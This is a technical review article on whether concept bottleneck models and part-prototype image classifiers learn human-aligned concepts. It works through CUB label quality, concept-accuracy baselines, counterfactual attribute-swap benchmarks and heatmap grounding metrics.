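# Do concept bottleneck and prototype-based vision models learn human-aligned concepts, and how can one tell?

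## The two kinds of model and what a human-aligned concept would be

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a class, such as the species of the bird in it. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that go straight from pixels to class, and people can't read the reasons for a prediction from the millions of numbers in between. Concept-based models add an intermediate step that people can read. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores a list of named concepts, such as "striped back", and then computes the class from those scores alone. A part-prototype network compares regions of the photograph with patches from its training images and adds up the similarity scores to choose a class.

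Both kinds of model give an explanation with each prediction. One might classify a bird as a woodpecker because its back is striped, and the other because its head looks like another woodpecker's head. Such explanations are useful only if, for example, the model's "striped back" is what a birdwatcher would call a striped back. Researchers often don't check such things. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, found that 26 of 101 core papers offered explanations by parts or by cases. Only four papers tested whether those explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflected what the model had computed.

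### A woodpecker through a concept bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a bird classifier that works in two steps. Given a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, a bird with a black-and-white barred back and red on its head, an image network g produces 112 concept scores. A single linear layer f then turns those scores into a score for each of 200 species. Predicting attributes first and classes second was already a decade-old idea. Koh and colleagues showed that almost any modern network can work this way if one resizes a layer to have one unit per concept and trains those units on concept labels.

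For the woodpecker, g might give "back pattern: striped" a probability of 0.97 and "back pattern: solid" 0.02 (the numbers are invented). The linear layer has a weight for every pair of concept and species. For each species, it multiplies each concept's score by its weight and adds up the products, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. The largest products serve as the explanation. If a score looks wrong, a person can overwrite it and have f compute the species again, which is called an intervention.

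Training needs photographs with both a species label and concept labels. There are two kinds of error to reduce, and the joint version of the model reduces them together:

loss = species error + λ × (sum of the 112 concept errors)

The number λ sets the weight given to the concepts in joint training. Koh and colleagues compared joint training with two alternatives. In sequential training, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns to predict species from g's scores. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's output only at test time. Joint training had the lowest species error of the three, at 19.9 percent, compared with 24.3 percent for sequential and 24.0 percent for independent training. An ordinary network without concept training had an error of 17.5 percent.

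Despite the joint model's advantage, its concept scores can drift away from their concepts when that helps to name the bird, because joint training also adjusts the concept layer to reduce the species error. In a parallel experiment on knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues set λ very low and got concept scores that matched the true concepts less well. When they then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model's error went up slightly.

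CBMs also differ in what passes through the bottleneck. A soft CBM passes on continuous concept scores, such as the 0.97 above. A hard CBM passes on only "present" or "absent". A concept embedding model (CEM) passes a vector per concept to the classifier, alongside the score that the user sees. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for these models, used vectors of 16 numbers, so the species layer receives 1,792 numbers instead of the 112 it receives in the plain bird model. A larger bottleneck can carry more information that no concept name covers.

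Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, and many newer CBMs avoid it. Some ask a language model to list the features that distinguish one species from another, then use a vision-language model such as CLIP to score how well each phrase fits the photograph. Others discover concepts first and name them later. DN-CBM, one of the systems that Alshami and colleagues tested, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's output. The autoencoder rewrites the output's 768 numbers in terms of 6,144 learned units, and DN-CBM then matches words to those units.

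Where a concept comes from affects what can be doubted about it. With human labels, the word is chosen first and the model is trained to make its score match the labels. With a language model's list, the word is also chosen first, but no person has marked which photographs it applies to, so the match between word and score depends entirely on the vision-language model. With discovered concepts, the score comes first and the word is a guess at what it measures.

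### The same woodpecker through a part-prototype network

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the original part-prototype network, and demonstrated it on this same species. An image network reduces the photograph, 224 pixels on a side, to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of a few hundred numbers that describes the image around that spot. The model also stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, each a vector of the same length as a cell's.

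For every prototype, the model measures the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the value finite when the match is perfect. The similarity is large for a close match and falls towards zero with distance. The model keeps only the highest of the 49 values, which measures how closely the best-matching part of the picture resembles the prototype. A final linear layer computes a weighted sum of these maxima for each species.

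In Chen and colleagues' test photograph, one red-bellied woodpecker prototype matched the bird's head with a similarity of 6.499, and another matched its wing with a similarity of 4.392. If ε is ignored, these similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125. With both weights at 1, their initial value in training, the two prototypes would add 10.891 to the total score for the red-bellied woodpecker class.

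Training runs in three stages. The first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, with this loss:

loss = species error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

The cluster cost is the distance from each training image's best-matching cell to the nearest prototype of its own species, averaged over images. Minimizing it gives every image at least one close match. The separation cost is the same quantity for prototypes of other species with the sign reversed, so minimizing it pushes those prototypes away. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training image of its species, so the model can show the prototype as a patch of a real photograph. The third stage refits the final weights and drives most links between prototypes and other species towards zero. On cropped bird photographs, the resulting networks came within 3.5 percentage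 points of the accuracy of ordinary ones, and some beat them.

ProtoPNet is trained only on species labels, so the words "head" and "wing" above are Chen and colleagues' interpretation of the pictures. The cluster and separation costs favour patches that distinguish species, whether or not people have a word for what the patches show. Chen and colleagues report that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one meaning, such as albatross heads or the yellow wing stripes of a warbler. They did not quantify this, because the labelled concept collection available at the time did not suit fine distinctions between birds.

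### The annotated datasets

Checking a concept against human judgement requires photographs in which people have marked the concepts. Most of these photographs come from three datasets. The counts below are those Alshami and colleagues used to test CBMs.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Concepts | What marks the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 | 200 | 112 attributes | 15 part points and a box around the bird |
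| PartImageNet | 24,067 | 158 | 40 parts | an outline of each part |
| Pascal-Part (images with one object) | 4,737 | 20 | 89 parts | an outline of each part |

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, is the usual test bed. Its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, describes 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. Koh and colleagues found the individual labels noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species then had.

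After the vote, every photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has the same 112 labels. With such class-level labels, a model that detects stripes would score the same as one that identifies the species and then outputs that species' standard list. Caltech also warns on the dataset's page that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to pretrain both models above, so the network may have already seen a CUB test photograph during training.

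The 15 points can show whether a prototype's patch contains the beak, but not how much of the patch lies outside the beak, because a point has no area.

PartImageNet is a fair test of where a model finds a part such as a head. He, Yang and colleagues (2021) had annotators outline parts pixel by pixel in images from 158 ImageNet classes, using one list of parts for each of 11 broad groups. All four-legged animals, for example, share "head", "body", "foot" and "tail", and a horn counts as part of the head. The lists contain 40 concepts in all, far too few to separate 158 classes. When Alshami and colleagues gave a classifier the true part labels, it reached only about 12 percent accuracy, so the dataset is a poor test of whether concepts can justify a class. Even the outlines involve some convention, because He and colleagues found no rule that would make all annotators draw the border between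 head and body in the same place.

Pascal-Part goes back to *Detect What You Can* (2014), which used detailed body-part masks for six kinds of animal, and now covers 20 classes. Its labels are fine-grained, with separate ones for the left and right ear and for the front and back wheel. Some parts are very small. In the training images, the mask of a left eyebrow covers 0.09 percent of the picture on average, while one cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers about 2 percent. A poor localisation score on such a part may therefore reflect the coarseness of the grid more than the concept.

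Of the three datasets, only CUB labels colours and patterns, but it is also the only one without part outlines. Checking "striped back" against a hand-drawn outline of the back therefore requires new annotations. Outlines are costly, and *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, a 2026 successor, still ranks PartImageNet, with 158 categories, as the broadest of the earlier part datasets.

### A definition of alignment

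Suppose a birdwatcher could change one feature of a scene at a time, such as the pattern on a bird's back, the length of its beak, the light, or the branch it sits on, while the rest of the photograph stayed the same. A model's "striped back" score is aligned if it responds to the back pattern and nothing else, and moves steadily in one direction as the stripes get stronger.

This picture comes from Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, who call the exercise name transfer. Someone who can tell which knob drives which score can safely give the score the knob's name. In symbols, let G₁ to Gₙ be the factors that produce the image, some of which the person understands, and let M be one of the model's scores. M is aligned if it can be written as

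M = μ(G, N)

where G is a single factor that the person understands and N is random noise unrelated to anything else. Two conditions apply:

- As long as G stays fixed, M does not change, even if someone forcibly changes every other factor.
- Averaged over the noise, M always rises or always falls as G increases.

Machine-learning researchers call the first condition disentanglement. Marconato and colleagues add the second because a score could depend only on beak length and still jump up and down as the beak grows, so that nobody could read the beak length from it. They also prove that aligned scores cannot suffer from leakage, meaning information about the class beyond what the concept conveys. In this definition, one forces a change in the world and observes the score, whereas in an intervention on a CBM, one changes the score and observes the predicted class.

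The definition is difficult to apply to birds. It is relative to a person, and Koh and colleagues mention that some CUB annotators called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. A score can align with one of these vocabularies and not the other. Many CUB concepts also cannot vary independently. "Red wing" and "black wing" are separate entries, but a wing that turns wholly red stops being black. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to blocks of concepts, so that all the wing-colour scores together must follow wing colour and nothing else. In 2023 they knew of no metric suited to interdependent concepts.

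The larger difficulty is that testers mostly work with photographs in which they can't vary one feature separately from the others. Barred backs appear together with woodpecker beaks and tree trunks, so a score that tracks the bars and a score that tracks the trunks may agree on every picture in the test set. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), which uses that term more broadly for AI systems and people sharing concepts at all, connects this problem to a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A native speaker points towards a rabbit and says "gavagai", and no amount of pointing settles whether the word means a rabbit or an undetached rabbit part. The paper's example from computer vision is a classifier that attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves.

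### Six claims to test separately

Nobody can test the whole definition at once on ordinary photographs, so it helps to split "human-aligned" into narrower claims. The table applies each claim to the woodpecker and lists the later section that covers it.

| Claim | What it would mean for the woodpecker | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|
| The score agrees with human labels | "Striped back" is high where people marked stripes and low where they did not | Checking concept accuracy and the labels behind it |
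| The score depends on the right region | It changes if the back changes and stays put if the branch does | Testing whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image |
| The score carries nothing else | Its exact value does not help to tell apart two equally striped species | Testing what else a concept score carries |
| The concept keeps one meaning across images | A prototype that matches the head here also matches heads elsewhere | Testing whether a prototype stays on one object part |
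| The concept deserves its name | The patch or word on display fits what the model responds to | Testing whether the displayed patch shows what a prototype responds to; Testing the name given to a concept after training |
| People understand it | A viewer can say what the concept is and use it correctly | Asking people whether the concepts make sense |

Agreement with labels is the easiest to measure, and Koh and colleagues used it as their estimate of alignment. They noted that the estimate would be exact only if the model were right on all possible inputs, and that a skewed test set can make a model that has learned a coincidence look aligned. Marconato and colleagues hold that concept accuracy cannot detect leakage at all. Alshami and colleagues have since found high concept accuracy together with weak grounding, meaning that the scores depend too little on the region showing the concept.

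Grounding and leakage both bear on the condition that other factors don't affect the score, but a model can pass on one and fail on the other. A "striped back" score might depend only on the back and still leak by responding to a shade of grey found in just one species. Or the model might infer the stripes from the red head, which is a grounding failure, but on a set of photographs where the two always occur together, the score would give the classifier no information beyond whether the back is striped.

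Keeping one meaning matters most for prototypes and discovered concepts, because no label fixed their meaning during training. A prototype also has no word attached, and its image patch serves as its name, so the fifth claim needs separate tests for pictures and words. This claim also involves faithfulness, which Marconato and colleagues distinguish from alignment. A patch may show something any birdwatcher would recognise and still misrepresent what the network computes.

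The definition of alignment only partly covers whether people understand a concept. Marconato and colleagues grant that someone can misread perfectly aligned concepts through inattention or because there are too many of them. They also think perfect alignment is unnecessary, since people can communicate while attaching slightly different meanings to the same words, and only the concepts that appear in an explanation have to be right. How much misalignment is acceptable then depends on the use, and presumably more is acceptable in a birdwatching app than in radiology.

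## Checking concept accuracy and the labels behind it

Most papers on CBMs evaluate their concepts with one number, concept accuracy. To compute it, researchers convert each concept score to "present" or "absent", usually with a probability threshold of 0.5, compare the result with the label, and average over all test images and concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird models had concept errors of 3.1 to 3.4 percent, or about 97 percent accuracy. By comparison, a linear model trained to predict the same concepts from the internal activity of an ordinary species classifier had an error of 9.3 percent.

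Koh and colleagues took low concept error as a sign of alignment and inferred that a person's corrections should work as intended. But in their own knee x-ray experiments, two versions of the model with similar task and concept accuracy responded quite differently to corrections. They concluded that these accuracies don't determine how well corrections will work. They also suspected that some concepts might be predicted badly even though the average error was low.

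Concept accuracy can also be misleadingly high because most birds lack most attributes. Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent labels at about 1 to 9, so a model that always outputs "absent" would be 90 percent accurate. The true figure for such a model may be closer to 80 percent. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested a CBM with a separately trained network for each concept. It almost never output "present" for an attribute they had added to a bird, yet its concept accuracy on CUB was 79.4 percent. Measures that ignore correct "absent" answers, such as the F1 score, distinguish better between models. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models reached an F1 score of 0.92 and the linear readout only 0.77, although their accuracies were six points apart.

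The concept accuracy a model needs also depends on how its classifier uses the concepts. At 97 percent accuracy, three or four of the 112 concept predictions for a photograph are wrong, and a classifier that takes a weighted sum of them can still get the class right, but some other rules don't tolerate errors. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which a model checks the 27 rows, columns and blocks of a Sudoku board and accepts the board only if all 27 are correct. If each check is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the model rejects three quarters of the valid boards.

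### When every bird of a species has the same labels

The labels are a bigger problem. In CUB, a single crowdworker, not a birding expert, labelled the attributes in each photograph. Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by the majority vote described earlier, which gives every photograph of a species the same 112 labels. They acknowledged exceptions, such as hidden body parts and differences by sex or age. Later researchers mostly kept the procedure. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) followed it because it raises overall performance, but warned that it can harm fairness in some cases.

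With such labels, a model that only recognises species gets a high concept accuracy, and it doesn't even need to be very good at that. Suppose it names the right one in 77 percent of photographs and outputs the list of a wrong species in the rest. If about one label in five is "present", the lists of two species picked at random agree on 68 percent of entries or more, simply because both consist mostly of "absent". The concept accuracy is then at least

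0.77 × 100 + 0.23 × 68 ≈ 93 percent

without the model having detected a single attribute. Models tend to confuse similar birds, whose lists have more in common. With 78 percent agreement between the confused species, the result is 95 percent.

An experiment by Koh and colleagues does not rule out that bottleneck models predict concepts from the look of the whole bird. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background in training and reshuffling the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models' species error was 48 to 50 percent, against 63 percent for an ordinary network, but their concept error was only about 7 percent. So the concept scores did not come mainly from the background. However, the models could still have relied on the bird's overall look, because the pasted bird was intact and its labels were still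 those of its species.

### The October 2026 label audit

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, went back to what the crowdworkers had marked in each photograph. They took all pairs of an image and one of the 112 concepts and counted how often the image's own label matched the label of its species:

agreement = matching pairs / all pairs ≈ 82 percent

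The annotators also recorded how certain they were, on a scale from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). Keeping only the labels with the highest certainty discards almost half of the pairs and raises agreement to only 84 percent, so uncertain labels are not the main cause of the disagreement.

Saralajew and colleagues found three causes of these conflicts. Some attributes are not visible in a given photograph, such as the leg colour of a swimming bird, but the species list still marks them as present. The vote also erases variation within a species, such as plumage that only the females have. And some annotators made mistakes, including one who described the body and tail of a bird when only its head was in the picture. In about 65 percent of the conflicts, the annotator had marked a concept that the species list lacks. The opposite conflict is also common. For 17 of the attributes, Bader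 and colleagues found that when the species list marks an attribute as present, annotators had marked it in only 57.5 percent of the photographs.

Now take a model with 95 percent concept accuracy on the species lists. With 82 percent agreement, the list and the annotator differ on about 20 of the 112 concepts in an average photograph. The model departs from the list on about six. Even if all six departures are in the annotator's favour, the model sides with the list against the annotator on some 14 concepts. Saralajew and colleagues measured this directly by scoring models on both sets of labels:

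| Model | Trained on | Accuracy on species labels | Accuracy on image labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | species labels | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| CEM | species labels | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| CBM | image labels | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| CEM | image labels | 84.1% | 79.8% |

The species lists themselves would score 82 percent in the last column. The models trained on them score about the same, as one would expect if they had learned to reproduce the lists.

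Saralajew and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that a model can get well above 82 percent on species labels only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the image. Their conclusion treats the image labels as the truth. If some of the annotators' mistakes are random slips, the majority vote corrects them, and a model that sees the attributes would agree with the species lists more often than the annotators do. The bottom half of the table fits this reading, since models trained on image labels matched the species lists better than they matched new image labels, but that result would also fit a model that relies on species cues. Random slips can't explain a correct score for a tail that is outside the frame, which the model must have inferred from something else.

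Image-level labels do not fully solve the problem. When the audit used them for both training and testing, the CEM's concept accuracy was 79.8 percent, but its AUC was only 66.6 percent. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so random guessing would give 50 percent. A variant that scores each concept from one small patch of the image had a lower accuracy of 74.8 percent but a higher AUC of 70.2 percent. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore favor the CEM, even though the variant is better at distinguishing images with a concept from images without it.

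In the same audit, Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the concepts alone can identify a species. They trained logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees on only the annotator's 112 yes-or-no labels for each photograph. The neural network did best, naming the right species in 37.5 percent of test cases, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing. They left out the species lists because each list is unique to its species, so a classifier could just look it up. Given the photographs, a CBM and a CEM reached 58.2 and 67.5 percent when trained on image labels, and 72.6 and 76.9 percent when trained on species labels.

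So the models use information that the annotators' labels don't contain. Saralajew and colleagues argue that 37.5 percent is the centre of a reference band, not a ceiling, for two reasons. The labels are noisy, so a model that detected the attributes more accurately than a crowdworker would beat a classifier given the crowdworker's labels. The labels are also yes or no, while an image model can pick up how red a belly is. Some of the gap may therefore come from better information about the named concepts, but how much is hard to say without better labels. The audit then looked for other sources of the extra accuracy, using leakage probes and tests of where in the image the scores come from.

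### The same comparison on three datasets

CUB might be a special case. Alshami and colleagues published CBM-Bench in November 2026 to test CBMs on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part with the same measures. Besides accuracy, the suite covers grounding, leakage, concept purity, and whether a few concepts are enough to determine the prediction. Alshami and colleagues compared six designs for models with labelled concepts, all built on the same image network, and trained each three times.

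Three of the six models are hard CBMs. AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another, so each can depend on the ones before it. SCBM-A and SCBM-G learn which concepts tend to vary together, SCBM-A separately for each image and SCBM-G once for the whole dataset. The three soft models are the plain CBM, the CEM, and MCBM, which adds noise to its concept values in training to remove information beyond the concept. The suite also covers five models that discover their own concepts, but their concept accuracy can't be measured without concept labels.

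In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy on the class and the second is the concept accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Bottleneck | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM | hard | 72 / 96 | 9 / 98 | 58 / 97 |
| SCBM-A | hard | 73 / 96 | 10 / 98 | 70 / 96 |
| SCBM-G | hard | 73 / 96 | 10 / 98 | 52 / 96 |
| Plain CBM | soft | 70 / 95 | 71 / 99 | 80 / 96 |
| CEM | soft | 73 / 96 | 75 / 98 | 81 / 96 |
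| MCBM | soft | 74 / 72 | 72 / 98 | 83 / 77 |
| Ordinary network | none | 73 | 77 | 89 |

On PartImageNet, every model has a concept accuracy of 98 or 99 percent, but the hard models classify only 9 or 10 percent of images correctly. Alshami and colleagues attribute this low class accuracy to the short concept list. Even the true part labels allow only about 12 percent class accuracy, so the hard models are close to that limit. The soft models have the same concept accuracy but classify 71 to 75 percent of images correctly. Beagles and tigers both have a four-legged animal's head, so the presence of that part can't distinguish them, and the soft models must be passing on more than which parts are present.

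The part counts that Alshami and colleagues list for the training images suggest that 98 percent accuracy is not proof that the models find the parts, even though PartImageNet's labels, unlike the processed CUB labels, differ from image to image. On average, an image contains only three of the 40 parts, so a model that always output "absent" would be right on 92 percent of the labels. The reported accuracies are also no higher than the almost 99 percent that a model would reach by recognising only which of the 11 broad groups the object belonged to and listing the parts that most members of that group show. Such a model would label every four-legged animal as having a head, a body and feet without checking for any of them.

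By the same calculation, always answering "absent" on Pascal-Part would score 91 percent, so the 96 and 97 percent in the table are only about five or six points above that baseline. MCBM's 77 percent is far below it, and its 72 percent on CUB is below the baseline there, although it has the best class accuracy of the six on both datasets. Its concept scores may rank images sensibly, with the threshold between "present" and "absent" in the wrong place. Concept accuracy can't distinguish this from a failure to learn the concepts.

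### Swapping one attribute at a time

A model that seems to recognize "yellow crown" may have learned only which birds have one. Testing this requires images of a yellow crown on a bird that normally has a different crown. SUB, a benchmark by Bader and colleagues, provides such images. Each of its 38,400 generated images shows one of 33 CUB species with one attribute replaced. The benchmark uses 32 replacement attributes and covers 768 combinations of species and attribute, with 50 images of each.

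Image generators often fail at this kind of request. FLUX, for example, tends to draw an ordinary blue jay when the prompt describes one with a yellow crown. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. To add the yellow crown, Bader and colleagues ran two generations side by side from the same noise, one for a blue jay with a yellow crown and one for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the two noise predictions wherever these were similar. They linked the two images strongly at the start and more weakly as generation went on, so that the yellow crown carried over while the first image remained a blue jay. They kept only the first image.

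They made 500 images for each combination, had a vision-language model check each image for the attribute, and kept the 50 in which the model was most confident. Volunteers checked 40 images per attribute, and the team dropped every attribute that the volunteers judged correct less than 90 percent of the time.

A model trained on CUB gets two scores:

- S⁺ is the share of images in which the model outputs "present" for the new attribute.
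- S⁻ is the share of images in which it outputs "absent" for the attribute that the new one replaced.

For the altered blue jay, S⁺ measures whether the model detects the yellow crown, and S⁻ measures whether it stops reporting a blue one. Bader and colleagues scored the 17 attributes that are also among the 112 used to train CBMs. A model that guesses "present" at random half the time would be expected to score 50 percent on each. If it guesses "present" only 20 percent of the time, S⁺ falls to 20 and S⁻ rises to 80. Because the two scores add up to 100 however often a random guesser answers "present", their sum is a more useful benchmark than either score alone.

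Alshami and colleagues ran their six CUB models on SUB. The results are in percent, and the last column adds the two scores.

| Model | S⁺ (new attribute detected) | S⁻ (old attribute dropped) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM | 33.9 | 50.2 | 84.0 |
| SCBM-A | 33.9 | 52.1 | 86.0 |
| SCBM-G | 30.7 | 51.1 | 81.9 |
| Plain CBM | 28.3 | 61.2 | 89.4 |
| CEM | 32.6 | 52.3 | 84.9 |
| MCBM | 32.9 | 58.9 | 91.8 |

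Every sum is below 100, which means that all six models do worse than chance and report the removed attribute more often than the one that replaced it. The plain CBM, for instance, reports the old attribute in 39 percent of images and the new one in 28 percent. Five of these models have concept accuracies of 95 or 96 percent on CUB itself. Alshami and colleagues, like Bader and colleagues before them, take this as a sign that the models have memorised each species' concept list.

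Bader and colleagues' own results are more mixed. Their jointly trained CBM scored 34.3 and 54.0, close to the figures above. Their CEM scored 45.7 and 87.2, which total well over 100, although they list it as below chance because its S⁺ is under 50. It followed the change much better than the CEM in CBM-Bench, even though its concept accuracy on CUB was only 81.3 percent, compared with 96 percent for the CBM-Bench model. Image-level labels helped an independently trained CBM a little, raising the sum from 92 to 106, but all of the gain came from outputting "present" less often, and S⁺ fell from 40.8 to 32.8.

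CBMs that take their scores from a vision-language model don't rely on CUB's labels, so Bader and colleagues also tested six of these. Each model had to choose one option from a group, for example one crown colour or none, which lowers chance for S⁺ to 9.3 percent and raises it for S⁻ to 90.7 percent. The models found the new attribute in 39 to 47 percent of images, far above chance, but they also picked the old attribute in 18 to 27 percent, two to three times as often as chance. They evidently detect the new attribute to some degree but are still biased towards the species' usual appearance.

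### Are generated images a fair test?

A network trained on photographs may misclassify generated images for reasons unrelated to concepts, such as odd textures. The way Bader and colleagues chose their 33 species partly addresses this problem. They generated 20 unaltered images of every CUB species and kept only the species for which an existing classifier, trained on CUB, got all 20 right. At least one network trained on the same photographs can therefore recognise the generated birds. But that network was not one of the CBMs under test, and testing those CBMs on unaltered generated birds would have been a better control.

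The pattern of errors is harder to explain by image quality. Strange textures should make a model's predictions more random and push the sum of the two scores towards 100. It is not obvious why they would make the model predict a blue crown more often than the yellow one in the picture.

The images could also be wrong. Volunteers judged 98.9 percent of the attributes correct, but Bader and colleagues had used the same check to remove bad attributes, so that figure is somewhat inflated. In a separate test, people picked the new attribute from a list of options in 94.0 percent of cases. The images depict the species less reliably. Volunteers recognised the intended bird more than half of the time for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90 percent of the time for only ten. Bader and colleagues reply that S⁺ needs only the attribute to be visible, whatever the bird. The species matters more for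 S⁻, because the "old" attribute comes from the species list. If the generated bird doesn't resemble its species, that attribute may already be missing for other reasons, which should make it easier to drop and so raise S⁻.

A concept score should reflect what is in the picture, and the definition of alignment in the previous section requires it to follow the crown when nothing else changes. This applies even though blue jays with yellow crowns don't exist and a model doesn't need to handle them to identify the species of real birds. A young bird that lacks its parents' colours poses the same problem in the wild. SUB comes closer to the definition than any test on ordinary photographs, and the low sums are strong evidence that these CUB models lack separate concepts for the attributes. The sums are weaker evidence about models trained on richer combinations of attributes, because the CUB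 models never saw combinations that would have forced them to separate crown from species.

Skirzyński and colleagues also generate the training data. Their pictures show 7,680 cartoon robots with nine body parts, and a known rule decides which of two types each robot belongs to. The labels are correct by construction, so annotator mistakes can't explain a model's failures. The researchers can then add label noise or withhold one foot shape to see how models fail. Models may not fail in the same way on photographs.

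### Checks to make on a concept dataset

CUB's faults are common ones. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found CUB in 72 of them. They examined the ten most popular datasets for noisy labels, missing labels, subjective concepts and the lack of a practical use, and every one had at least one of these problems. Before relying on a concept accuracy figure, a reader can check the following:

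- Compare the labels of several images from the same class. If they are identical, the figure can't separate detecting concepts from recognising the class, and the model needs a second score on labels made for each image.
- Find out who labelled the images and how many people looked at each one. Where two sets of labels exist, compute their agreement. A model that scores far above it on one of the sets has probably learned something about how that set came about.
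- Look for missing labels that turned into "absent". In the knee x-ray data, radiologists assessed most of the concepts only in patients with signs of osteoarthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, entered zero for everyone else, and then had to merge the two mildest grades of the disease because the concepts could no longer tell them apart.
- Work out what a model would score by always answering "absent", and by recognising the class or a broad group of classes and listing its usual concepts. Only the part of the figure above these baselines counts as evidence, and AUC or separate accuracies for present and absent labels will show it more clearly.
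- Train a classifier on the true concept labels alone. If it does much worse than the CBM, as on CUB with image labels and on PartImageNet, the CBM's class accuracy is no evidence for its concepts. If it is almost perfect, the labels may simply be a code for the class.
- Count how often each concept occurs without its usual companions. If striped backs appear only on woodpeckers, no accuracy figure from that dataset can show that a model has learned stripes, and the test needs edited or generated images.

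## Testing whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image

The SUB results suggest that a CUB model's crown score doesn't depend on the crown alone. A concept score is grounded when it depends on the image region that shows the concept. Researchers test this by measuring how much of a heatmap falls on the right part, checking whether the strongest response lies near it, or hiding the part and seeing whether the score changes.

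### Early evidence from heatmaps

An attribution map is a heatmap that estimates how much each pixel or region contributed to a score. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made such maps for CBMs trained on CUB in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually changes a neutral image into the photograph and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the concept score along the way.

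Margeloiu and colleagues tried three attribution methods. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the maps for "leg colour" highlighted the leg. The maps came from training photographs whose concepts the models had predicted correctly, so wrong predictions don't explain these results. But Margeloiu and colleagues showed only a few pictures and computed no score. They also suspected that existing attribution methods might not suit concept bottleneck models.

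A single map can also look right by accident. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby et al., 2023) found that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. For a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, one model's maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill looked much alike. Someone who saw only the breast map might conclude that the striped-breast score depended on the breast. Comparing the maps of several concepts on the same photograph is an easy way to catch this mistake.

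### How much of the heatmap falls on the part

The Energy Pointing Game (EPG) replaces visual inspection with a number. It needs an attribution map for one concept and an outline of the region that shows the concept:

EPG = positive attribution inside the outline / positive attribution in the whole image

Suppose a photograph consists of 16 equal squares and the bird's back fills two of them. The map for "striped back" has values of 3 and 2 on the back, 4 on the head, 1 on a branch, −2 on a patch of sky, and 0 elsewhere. Negative values count as zero, so the back holds 5 of the map's total of 10, and the score is 0.5. A map spread evenly over the photograph would score 2/16, or 0.125, because the back covers that share of the image. The map's score is four times that. If the back filled half the photograph, an even spread would also score 0.5.

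In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues computed EPG for their six CBMs with three attribution methods. Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of features near the end of the network and weights each feature by its effect on the concept score. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the score's sensitivity to that pixel. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a finer pixel map. The table gives the lowest and highest model averages, next to the average share of the image that the outlined regions cover.

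| Dataset | Share of image | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.12 (whole bird) | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet | 0.07 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.05 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

On Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient score barely higher than attribution spread evenly over the image would, even though five of the six models have a concept accuracy of 96 or 97 percent. On PartImageNet, Grad-CAM scores about 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as an even spread would. These comparisons are approximate because the shares used for the even spread come from uncropped training images, while the models receive cropped ones.

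The maximum Grad-CAM score is also lower for small parts. For a left eyebrow in Pascal-Part, a map that highlighted only the correct cell of a 7 by 7 grid would score about 0.04, because the cell is much larger than the eyebrow. A low score is therefore weak evidence of poor grounding for an eyebrow, but stronger evidence for a torso, which covers 16 percent of the image.

The CUB scores are higher, but they seem to come from an easier test. CUB has no part outlines, and the region sizes Alshami and colleagues list for it match whole birds. If those are the regions they used, a "striped back" score that depended entirely on the head could get a perfect EPG. They point out that all three methods score lower on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB, but the regions in those two datasets are also smaller, so attribution spread evenly over the image would score lower on them too.

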